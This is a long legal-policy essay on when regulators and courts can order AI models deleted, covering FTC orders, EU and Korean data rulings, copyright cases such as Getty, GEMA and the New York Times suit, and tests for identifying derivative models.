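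The decision did not mention models, and it left the FTC free to seek non-monetary orders. Gesser and colleagues argue that the decision made deletion more valuable to the agency. But the remedy predates the decision, since the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement three months earlier. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* noted at the time that Everalbum would owe money only if it later violated the order.

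*AMG* also gives companies a good argument against deletion. If deletion is meant to take away what a company gained from past deception, it looks like the backward-looking relief that the Court refused to allow. Calling it "disgorgement" strengthens that argument. Administrative orders are open to a similar objection, because in 1974 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could not use a cease-and-desist order to make a company refund its customers.

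The FTC's best answer is that a company running a model is still using the data that trained it, so the violation continues. This is persuasive if the model can reproduce someone's photo or messages, but less so if it reveals nothing about anyone. The company could also point out that a ban on using the model would stop the violation just as well. The Cambridge Analytica order included such a ban, permanently barring that company from "receiving any benefit" from the data or anything derived from it. The FTC would then have to explain why a company must also destroy the model. It could reply that a ban is hard to police while the files exist.

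The FTC has a stronger legal basis for seeking model deletion in children's cases such as WW and Edmodo, because they involve violations of a specific rule. Another section of the FTC Act lets a court grant the relief needed to redress injury caused by such a violation. A court would still have to decide whether destroying a model redresses the children's injury.

### Data protection authorities outside the United States

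European regulators can act even if a company has not broken a promise. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process any personal data and an additional justification to process sensitive data such as health information. Because the forum's messages are about patients' illnesses, Pellworth would face much greater legal risk in Europe.

Regulators can order a company to erase personal data, but it is disputed whether a model contains any. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so training one unlawfully would not by itself make using it unlawful. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, when it answered questions from Ireland's regulator. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data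 from it, or of getting the data in answer to a query, is insignificant. A chatbot that sometimes repeats a patient's message from its training data fails that test.

The board then considered how unlawful training affects the later use of a model in three situations:

- The developer keeps personal data in the model and runs it. Whether the original violation makes this use unlawful depends on the case.
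- Another company runs a model that still contains personal data. That company must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully.
- The developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it. The original violation should not affect the model's later use.

Pellworth's bank is in the second situation. It did nothing wrong when it bought its version of the model, but it could still be in breach if it never asked where the training data came from. Pellworth could escape under the third situation if it managed to make its chatbot anonymous. An American company under an order like Everalbum's does not have that option, because the order applies to a model based on its origin, regardless of what the model now contains.

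The board's opinion gives regulators a way to justify ordering a model's deletion, but European authorities have preferred milder measures against large language models. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts, and the case ended without an order to delete Grok. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, until it had added privacy notices and controls. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training without a proper legal basis, and required a publicity campaign but did not order deletion.

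South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found in January 2025 that the payment service Kakao Pay had sent data on about 40 million users to the Chinese company Alipay without their consent. Many of these users had never paid Apple through Kakao Pay. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored how likely each customer was to have too little money to pay Apple for purchases. The commission fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. This was a true model-deletion order outside the United States, but like the FTC's orders, it concerned a narrow model built almost entirely from the disputed data.

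### Deleting a model for what it does

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition system wrongly matched customers to people the company suspected of crimes, and that staff then followed those customers around, banned them from stores or called the police. This, rather than deception in obtaining photos, was the agency's main complaint about face recognition. Christina Lee compares this kind of case to a product recall.

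The deletion clause still followed the same pattern as in the data cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) covered the photos and videos used or collected in running the system, and any models derived from them "in whole or in part". If a supplier had trained the underlying face-recognition model on other people's photos, the order would not have required deleting that model, even if it had misidentified many customers.

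The order also barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the company also had to stop using automated biometric systems if it could not control the risks to customers. These terms applied regardless of what data had trained the system, so a ban on use suits a harmful model better than an order to delete whatever came from certain photos.

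People who blame a chatbot for an injury or a death can also ask a court to have the model deleted or the service taken offline. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Her complaint asked for algorithmic disgorgement, or deletion, of models developed with improperly obtained data, including data from minors. This request was based on how the company had made its models, although her main allegation was that its chatbot had harmed her son. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so the court never decided whether she could have the models deleted. Two Texas families who sued Character Technologies in December 2024 asked the court to take its service offline until the company fixed the dangers.

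The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports such lawsuits, lists seven active cases against OpenAI in San Francisco's state court. Several concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Deleting the model's weights would add little protection for ChatGPT's users unless OpenAI would otherwise restore it, and the company could argue that an order not to restore it would be enough. Plaintiffs would have a stronger case for deletion if they could show that OpenAI had unlawfully used their children's conversations to train a model it still runs.

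Deleting a model for what it does makes the most sense when nobody can fix it and it has no lawful use worth keeping. The clearest example is a model fine-tuned to produce sexual images of children. A filter would not help, because the owner could remove it, and every copy of the weights is dangerous in itself. Few commercial chatbots are like that, so a narrower order would usually be enough.

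## Destruction of models under copyright law

US copyright law expressly lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can reproduce them. This gives copyright owners a firmer basis for seeking a model's destruction than the FTC has, because the FTC must infer its power to order deletion from a statute that doesn't mention models. The New York Times has asked a court to use this power under copyright law against OpenAI's models. No court appears to have ordered the destruction of a generative model on copyright grounds, though a German court came close in July 2026 when it ordered an AI music company to stop storing six songs in its model.

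### What section 503 allows

Suppose a patient named Ruth posted a long diary of her illness on the forum that Pellworth copied, and the chatbot now reproduces most of it for anyone who asks. Ruth owns the copyright, because authors generally own what they write, even when they post it on someone else's website. She has to register it with the US Copyright Office before she can sue.

Once Ruth sues, she can ask the judge to impound the model, or take it into the court's custody, on terms the judge decides. Section 503(a), in the U.S. Code's *Remedies for infringement* (2024), applies to copies that the plaintiff claims the defendant made or used unlawfully, to articles that can reproduce them, and to related business records. Impounding every copy of the weights would stop the chatbot before Ruth had proved anything, so courts usually require much the same showing as for a preliminary injunction.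 The publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* failed to make the showing for a preliminary injunction. A judge could more easily justify having a neutral custodian keep one copy as evidence while the chatbot continued to run.

If a copyright owner wins an infringement suit, section 503(b) of the U.S. Copyright Act lets the judge order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of the infringing copies. The judge can order the same for plates, molds, tapes, film negatives and "other articles by means of which" someone may reproduce the copies.

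The 1976 Copyright Act added the words "other reasonable disposition". According to a legislative note in the U.S. Code, they allow a court to order the sale of the articles, give them to the plaintiff or find another solution that would "avoid needless waste". A judge could therefore let Pellworth keep its model until it had trained a replacement without the diary. Giving the model to Ruth would make little sense, since nearly everything in it comes from other people.

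### A copy, or a means of making copies

Ruth could argue that the model is itself a copy of her diary. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed by any method now known or later developed" and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. A disk that stores the weights is a material object, so the dispute is over whether it also stores the diary.

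She could also argue that the model is a means of making copies, like a photographic negative. Read literally, the statute would then cover any model that can output the diary, whatever its weights contain. Pellworth could respond that the plates, molds and negatives listed in the statute each carry a particular work, while a general-purpose chatbot is more like a printing press, which can reproduce anything and is not listed. If the judge agreed, the model would count as a means of making copies only if it contained the diary, in which case it would already be a copy.

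Other countries have narrower rules about copying equipment. A British court can order a defendant to hand over an article "specifically designed or adapted" to copy a particular work. German law allows the destruction of devices used mainly to make the unlawful copies, unless that would be disproportionate. Pellworth's chatbot would probably fall outside both rules. Section 503 has no such limits, so the argument that a model is copying equipment is stronger in the United States.

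Ruth must prove infringement whichever argument she uses. Pellworth would rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. If fair use covered both the training and the finished model, the judge would have no infringing copy to order destroyed, even if the model's weights contained the diary.

### Do weights contain the works that trained them?

Each document changes the model's weights slightly during training, and those changes interfere with changes from millions of other documents, so nobody can open a file of weights and find Ruth's diary as a block of text. The model mostly learns patterns that many documents share. But if a text is very unusual or appears many times in the training data, the model may also learn the text itself. Engineers call this memorization and usually try to prevent it.

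Researchers can test for memorization by giving a model the start of a passage and calculating how likely it is to continue word for word. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues did this with open-weight models in 2025. They found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, but that the largest models had not memorized most of the books in the test.

Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it in the ordinary copyright sense. They don't think it matters that the copy is spread across many weights, since a compressed file also looks nothing like the original. The opposing view is that a model only stores statistics and generates the text afresh in response to a prompt. This is partly true, because a language model can produce any sentence with some tiny probability, and nobody would say that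 it contains every sentence. But a model that reliably continues a diary for pages is not producing those words by chance.

The sensible conclusion is that a model contains copies of some of its training works but not others, and that a plaintiff needs evidence about the particular work. This complicates deletion. If a model has memorized one book in a million, that copy is unlawful and the rest of the model may be lawful, but nobody can cut just that book out of the file.

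### The English ruling in Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training at the end of the trial, and both sides now accept that the training happened outside the UK. Getty was left with a claim about importing. Under British law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that "making" the model's weights included all the copying of photographs during training, and that Stability had therefore supplied an infringing copy whenever someone in Britain downloaded the model.

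Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025, but she accepted one important part of Getty's case in her judgment, Judiciary UK's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Stability had argued that only a physical object could be an infringing "article". She held that an electronic file could be one too, because otherwise copyright owners would lose protection whenever someone distributed a work over the internet.

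But Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. Getty relied on an earlier case about a memory chip that held a pirated video game for a fraction of a second. Smith replied that the chip was an infringing copy during that time because the game was in it. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs, so she considered the copying involved in developing them "of no relevance".

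An expert witness, Professor Brox, compared the size of one training dataset, about 220 terabytes, with that of the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion, 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is roughly 64,000 times as large, so the weights can't contain all the images, but the comparison doesn't rule out that they contain some. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

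Getty never claimed that the weights contained its photographs, and there was no evidence that the model had memorized any of them. The ruling therefore leaves open what would happen to a model that had memorized a work. Under Smith's own test, such a model might well be an infringing copy.

Smith clearly rejected the idea that unlawful copying during training taints the finished model, which is the idea the FTC's orders rest on. If Pellworth's chatbot had learned from Ruth's diary but could not recite it, an order worded like the FTC's would cover the chatbot, but Smith's reading of copyright law would not.

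Getty won only on some trademark claims, over generated images that bore its watermarks. In the High Court's December ruling on the form of the order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith noted that Stability had given a voluntary undertaking and had already retired every version of the relevant models. She refused to attach a warning about punishment for disobedience, which she thought "unnecessarily inflammatory". She also let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", because no court had considered the question for an AI model and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

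### The Munich rulings against OpenAI and Suno

A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court held that a model's weights can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that the chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions.

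The judges were convinced that the lyrics were in the models, ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o. In passages quoted by datenrecht.ch, they held that a model reproduces a text, in the legal sense, if it contains the text in a form that can be extracted. German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to memorization in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

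The Munich and London courts might have reached the same result on the same evidence. GEMA alleged and proved memorization, while Getty did not allege it.

GEMA then sued Suno, a US company whose AI generates songs, and largely won on July 31, 2026. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro* describes a 143-page judgment in which the judges analyzed the music themselves. They applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and concluded that fair use did not protect it, but US courts do not have to follow that conclusion. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* adds that only collecting societies like GEMA can bring claims over foreign training in this way, so a photographer or novelist could not simply do the same.

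The table compares the three rulings.

| Case | Did the weights contain the works? | What the court ordered | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty v. Stability AI (London, 2025) | No, and Getty did not claim that they did | Nothing on copyright | Getty has permission |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich, 2025) | Yes, the song lyrics | Stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany; provide information; pay damages | Pending |
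| GEMA v. Suno (Munich, 2026) | Yes, six songs | Stop training on the songs, storing them in the model and offering that model in Germany; provide information; pay damages | Not yet final when CMS summarized it |

None of these orders requires anyone to destroy a model. As Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* describes the ban on storage, OpenAI might comply by running its models on servers outside Germany. It would still have to keep the chatbot from reciting the lyrics to German users. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's appeal was still under way after the Suno ruling.

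The court forbade Suno to store the six songs "as parameters", meaning in the model's weights. A filter on the model's output would not satisfy that part of the order, because the songs would still be in the weights. Suno could retrain the model without them or try to make it unlearn them. Withdrawing the model from Germany might also be enough if the ban on storage covers only German servers. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000.

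Suno's simplest option is to pay GEMA for a license. The law firm CMS notes that Suno must stop using the works without consent, so a license would solve the problem. GEMA wants this too. Its statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, treats the case as a victory for licensing and fair pay, and GEMA's songwriters would earn nothing from a destroyed model.

The EU's top court may soon affect these appeals, because German copyright law has to follow EU rules on what counts as reproduction. The court's first generative AI case concerns Google's Gemini and news content. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026, according to *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026). The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to.

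### The New York Times's request

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train the GPT models. It asked for money, an injunction, and the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times ...". When *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) analyzed the case, it was still in discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, and the court had not decided whether anyone had infringed copyright.

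OpenAI's main defense is that training is fair use because it turns articles into something new. The Times may get some help from a 2026 appeals court decision against a defunct startup that had used material from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a rival research tool. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges made clear the case did not involve generative AI.

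If the Times wins, OpenAI will probably argue that a court should order destruction only when no other remedy is adequate, and never when it would prevent lawful uses. The first argument is based on the *eBay* test for injunctions. Damages, a license fee or a filter could address much of the harm to the Times. In support of the second, OpenAI could argue that hardly any of ChatGPT's answers involve the newspaper. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, partly because they had substantial lawful uses.

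Section 503(b) does not contain either condition. The Sony case also concerned a manufacturer's liability for its customers' copying, whereas the Times accuses OpenAI of doing the copying itself. On Cooper and Grimmelmann's view of memorization, a model that has memorized Times articles is a copy of them, and the section makes no exception for copies that also have other uses. This broader reading better describes what the statute allows. But the statute says that a court "may" order destruction, so a judge who accepts the broader reading can still refuse to order it, and the arguments about adequacy and lawful uses are good reasons to refuse.

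Roberts, a law professor at Louisiana State University, takes a middle position. She sees the lawsuit as a complaint about unjust enrichment, in which OpenAI allegedly profited from journalism that someone else paid for. The usual remedy is to make the wrongdoer give up its profits. A court would count only net profits. The Times would need substantial evidence of how much of those profits came from its articles, but it would not have to prove that it lost an equal amount.

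She considers destroying a model riskier because its lawful and unlawful learning are probably mixed together, so complete destruction would usually go further than the wrong justifies. She would require a causal link between the infringing material and whatever the court erases. She also insists that erasure must not be a punishment, because a defendant facing punishment is entitled to the protections of a criminal trial. If the Times proves conscious wrongdoing, she would accept "partial destruction to the extent feasible."

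The principle is sound, but it is unclear what partial destruction of a model would mean. A court can order OpenAI to delete only a training set, or only one fine-tuned version made largely from Times articles, but it cannot order the company to delete the 0.1% of a model's weights that came from the Times, because no such portion exists. In most cases, Roberts's causal test would rule out deleting a large model, and the court would have to choose among money, filters and retraining.

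Roberts also notes that AI companies' offers to pay for licenses weaken the case for destruction made by the Times and other publishers, because a price for the articles suggests that money can repair the harm. She thinks the Times and OpenAI may be wise to negotiate, with the threat of destruction pushing OpenAI toward a deal. Texas made a similar demand for destruction when it sued Meta over face recognition. The case ended with a $1.4 billion payment from Meta and no order against its algorithms.

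The New York Times sued OpenAI when GPT-4 was the company's best model, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. As in Getty's case, the models in the original complaint may be out of service before a court rules on them. An order to destroy them would then have little effect unless it also covered their successors.

### The Bartz v. Anthropic settlement

The largest AI copyright settlement so far did not require Anthropic to destroy its models. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024 for training its Claude models on their books. Anthropic had bought and scanned many printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library.

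In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, even assuming, as the authors contended, that the trained models retained compressed copies of them. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave infringing copies to its users. The ruling shows why proving memorization may not be enough in the United States, at least when the copies stay inside the model.

Alsup sent the separate claim over keeping the pirated library to trial. The class eventually covered about 482,000 books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proof of loss, with the upper end for willful infringement, so Anthropic could have owed from about $360 million to $72 billion. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees.

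Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them within 30 days of final judgment, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. It did not agree to destroy any models, and Alsup's ruling on training had left the authors with little basis for demanding that it do so. An order with the FTC's usual wording would have required Anthropic to destroy every model it had trained on any of the pirated books.

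The settlement gives Anthropic no license for future training and releases only claims over past conduct. An author who can show that a later Claude model reproduces her book for users could still sue and ask the court to order the model destroyed under section 503.

Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval in September 2025. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement to July 2026, which is too late for the agreement itself but might be the date of final approval. Neither final approval nor the destruction of the files is confirmed. The last $450 million is not due until September 2027.

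## What counts as a derivative of a model

If a court ordered Pellworth to erase only its chatbot's weights, the company could keep selling the compressed version it made for phones. An order that also covered derivatives would prevent this, but lawyers and engineers use the word in different ways. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if someone made it by compressing or further training an existing model, rather than training a new one from scratch. This definition leaves out a new model trained on the chatbot's answers, which may do the same job almost as well.

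### How developers make one model from another

An exact copy has the same weights as the original, whatever its file name. A finished model is made from its checkpoints, so an order that covered only models made from the chatbot would miss the chatbot's own checkpoints. If Pellworth saved a checkpoint before the forum's messages entered the training data, it contains nothing learned from them, and the company could restart training from it.

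A quantized model stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The model's answers change little. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 fixed prompts and compared the 20 next words or word fragments that ranked highest near the end of each model's calculation. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, 8-bit versions scored 0.92 against their originals and 4-bit versions 0.82 to 0.85. Developers can also shrink a model by pruning it, which means removing some of its parts and usually retraining the rest.

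Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, and the new model keeps most of what the original learned. But it can be extensive. Llemma's developers built their mathematics model by starting from Meta's Llama 2 family and adding 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, more than a third of what Llama 2 had received.

Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. Suppose one layer of Pellworth's chatbot has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers. A common type of adapter stores two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The computer multiplies them and adds the result to the original grid. The adapter holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the layer. It is useless alone, but anyone who has a leaked copy of the chatbot can add the adapter and recreate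 the fine-tuned model. An order should name adapters expressly, because Pellworth could argue that a file containing none of the chatbot's weights does not derive from the chatbot.

Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. It usually works only if the models have the same structure and a common ancestor. Merging creates a loophole in deletion orders because a company may be able to recover a deleted model from a merged one. Suppose Pellworth averages its chatbot with a sister model, then deletes only the chatbot. If a weight is 0.30 in the merged model and 0.20 in the sister model, it must have been 0.40 in the chatbot. Pellworth could repeat this calculation for every weight and recover the whole chatbot, apart from rounding errors.

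Distillation trains a new model (the student) on another model's answers, which copies behavior without copying weights. The student can have a different size and structure, and it can take its starting weights from one model and its training answers from another. The Chinese company DeepSeek made several small models by starting with weights from the Qwen and Llama families and training them on answers from its own R1 model. An order to delete everything derived from R1 would not cover these models if it defined derivatives only by shared weights.

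A model's text can also end up in the training data of models that nobody meant as copies. Pellworth might have its chatbot write practice questions for the successor, or another company might collect chatbot answers that users had posted online. The later model may gain a useful skill from this text, or it may gain nothing noticeable.

### The FTC's phrase and California's definition

The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" covers models made with any amount of the disputed data. Read literally, it would include a model trained on a billion photos even if only one of them was unlawful.

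The phrase is also unclear about indirect uses. Suppose Pellworth used the forum's messages only to test two finished models, and sold the one that did better. The messages helped it develop the product, though they did not change any weights. Or suppose it trained a small filter on the messages and used the filter to choose web pages for the successor's training. The successor never processed a message, but the messages affected which pages it was trained on. The FTC could argue that "in part" covers both.

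There is a good reason to count a model as a derivative however little unlawfully obtained data it was trained on. The company that took the data often has the only records of how it used them, and a minimum percentage would reward it for keeping poor records. But the FTC mostly applied this standard to narrow models. Applied to a large general-purpose model, it could require a company to delete a very expensive product over a trivial amount of data.

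The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, started from the parent model instead. A "covered model" was mainly one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The bill defined a "covered model derivative" as any of the following:

- "An unmodified copy of a covered model"
- a copy "subjected to post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
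- a copy "fine-tuned using a quantity of computing power not exceeding three times 10^25" operations, if that computing power cost more than $10 million
- a copy "combined with other software"

A company that used more computing power than this to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties itself. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing limit.

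The minimum cost for fine-tuned copies is odd, because removing a model's safeguards can be cheap, yet a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would not have met the third definition. The minimum may have been a late addition or a drafting mistake, since Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm summarizing a July draft, listed fine-tuned copies without mentioning one. A court could have tried to include cheap copies under the fourth definition, because almost every model runs with other software, but then the $10 million condition would have had almost no effect.

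The table compares the two approaches. It assumes that the parent model learned from the disputed data and was large enough for SB 1047.

| Kind of derivative | FTC's "in whole or in part" | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint | Yes, if it dates from after the disputed data entered training | Only if it was large enough to be a covered model itself |
| Quantized copy | Yes | Yes |
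| Fine-tuned copy | Yes | Only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million |
| Adapter by itself | Probably | Probably not, since it is not a copy |
| Merged model | Yes | Probably, as a copy combined with other software |
| Distilled model | Arguably | Only if it was large enough to be a covered model itself |
| Later model trained on some of the parent's text | Arguably | Only if it was large enough to be a covered model itself |

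SB 1047's shutdown duty covered a derivative that met the bill's definition only if the developer controlled it. The FTC's phrase has no such limit, though an order binds only the company it names.

SB 1047's definition is easier to apply because a company can look up what it did and what it spent. But it doesn't cover distillation, so a developer that had to shut down a dangerous model could have kept running a smaller model trained on its outputs, with many of the same abilities.

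### Four tests applied to one family

A legislature or court could define derivatives in at least four ways. No law sets the percentages below, which are only for illustration. A model counts as a derivative of Pellworth's chatbot under:

1. the weights test, if any of its weights began as a copy of the chatbot's weights, or of the weights of another model that meets this test;
2. the outputs test, if the chatbot wrote at least 10% of the text used to train it;
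3. the behavior test, if it gives the same answer as the chatbot to at least 80% of a fixed list of questions;
4. the value test, if the chatbot contributed at least 50% of its value.

For the value test, the share is

s = (V − V₀) / V

where V is what the model is worth and V₀ is what the best model its developer could have made for the same money without the chatbot would be worth. If the bank's version is worth $10 million and the bank could otherwise have had one worth $3 million, the chatbot's share is 70%.

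Suppose there are six other models. Pellworth has the phone version and the successor, which it trained from new random weights using some of the chatbot's writing. The bank has its fine-tuned version. A legal publisher licensed the chatbot and retrained it on a very large collection of court decisions. A rival trained a student model from scratch entirely on the chatbot's answers. A company with no connection to Pellworth built a similar model by training on many of the same public web pages.

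| Model | Weights test | Outputs test | Behavior test | Value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone version | Delete | Keep (0%) | Delete (97%) | Delete (95%) |
| Bank version | Delete | Keep (0%) | Delete (85%) | Delete (70%) |
| Legal model | Delete | Keep (0%) | Keep (62%) | Keep (20%) |
| Student | Keep | Delete (100%) | Delete (82%) | Delete (80%) |
| Successor | Keep | Keep (2%) | Keep (66%) | Keep (4%) |
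| Lookalike | Keep | Keep (0%) | Delete (83%) | Keep (0%) |

Only the successor gets the same result under all four tests. The outputs test excludes the phone version, although it is nearly the same product as the chatbot, because quantizing a model doesn't involve training on its outputs. The weights test excludes the student. If courts used only that test, a company expecting a deletion order could distill its model, hand over the original and keep the student.

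The lookalike shows why similar behavior alone should never make a model a derivative. Its developer did nothing wrong and may never have heard of Pellworth. Such a resemblance could easily occur. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on identical data, with no weights in common, had an average similarity score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents. There were three pairs in each group, and the gap nearly disappeared after a correction for shared vocabulary, but even equal scores would undermine the behavior test. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative.

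The value test's column looks the most sensible, but the test depends on a model that nobody built, so experts for each side would guess at V₀ and reach very different figures. The test would also break down if someone released a free model as good as Pellworth's chatbot. V₀ would then rise almost to V, and even an exact copy of the chatbot could count as a model that got none of its value from the original.

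The legal model is the hardest case because it descends from the chatbot, but most of its value comes from the publisher's work. Destroying it would harm the publisher far more than Pellworth. A payment to the forum would usually be fairer, unless the model still reproduces patients' messages.

The results also depend on the cutoffs. Lowering the outputs test to 1% would count the successor as a derivative, and raising the behavior test to 90% would count only the phone version. A percentage of text also doesn't show what the text contains. If the successor's 2% consists of medical answers that the chatbot learned from the forum, it may matter more than 20% of random conversation.

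A model should probably count as a derivative if it meets either the weights test or the outputs test, and value should affect only the choice of remedy. Similar behavior can then justify investigating a model, but not deleting it.

### How well experts can detect descent

The most reliable methods compare weights directly. A developer starts training by filling the network with random numbers, so the order of its internal units is arbitrary. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change that order. If thousands of units in one model each best match the unit in the same position in another, chance is not a plausible explanation.

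*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same Llama design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and the heavily retrained Llemma. It gives each pair a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated, and for the related pairs this was practically zero. Two models trained in almost the same way on the same data, but from different random starts, did not produce a comparably low p-value.

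An owner can defeat the basic version of this test by rearranging a model's units without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that still works after such rearrangements and after someone retrains individual layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked consistent with chance. It can also match parts of models, so a court could in principle target one component. The researchers used it to identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

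A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. If Pellworth had built its chatbot on a public Llama model, every other model built on the same one would match the chatbot, though few would be derived from it. The test also treats a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher by definition. It requires both sets of weights, which a suspect company will rarely provide unless a court orders it to.

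Without the weights, an investigator can only query the suspect model through its public service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to check whether the suspect model agrees with the original more often than unrelated control models do. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) improved on this by choosing 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently got wrong in an unusual way, then looking for the same mistakes in the suspect model.

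Stemma caught 87.8% of related model pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones, while four older methods caught between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap came from differences in how the questions were formatted for each model. When all models received the same plain formatting, Stemma caught 89.8% and the best older method caught 81.6%.

A 1% false positive rate can mislead a court when few of the models tested are real derivatives. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, of which 10 derive from Pellworth's chatbot. Stemma would flag about nine of the real derivatives and about ten unrelated models, so more than half of the accused companies would be innocent. The 1% figure is based on about seven errors in 672 unrelated pairs. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the method as the sole basis for enforcement, and they did not test it against a company trying to evade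 it.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found stronger evidence in the order of the training data. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and in all but six the probability of the match arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The test works only if the original developer kept a record of the order. The main version also requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to pieces of text, or many queries to estimate them.

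Distillation is harder to detect because the student has none of the teacher's weights. The best evidence comes from watermarks, which are secret statistical patterns that a developer adds to its model's choice of words. A student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the pattern. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) searched for this trace in 1,200 students trained on mathematical reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, they detected 79% of the students with one watermark setting and 45% with another. The previous best method detected 29% and 1.3%. The trace survived quantization and pruning, but further training on unmarked text made it harder to detect from the student's answers.

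Watermarks help a developer only if it used them before the copying happened. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, but rivals have already collected answers from many models that had no watermarks. Some methods detect copying without watermarks. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports perfect accuracy, but in a test with only one teacher model and one family of student models.

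Even a perfect detector of this kind would not be enough to apply the outputs test, because a court would also need to know whether the chatbot wrote 2% of the training text or 20%. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found existing methods ineffective at identifying which texts a developer had used for distillation and proposed a better one.

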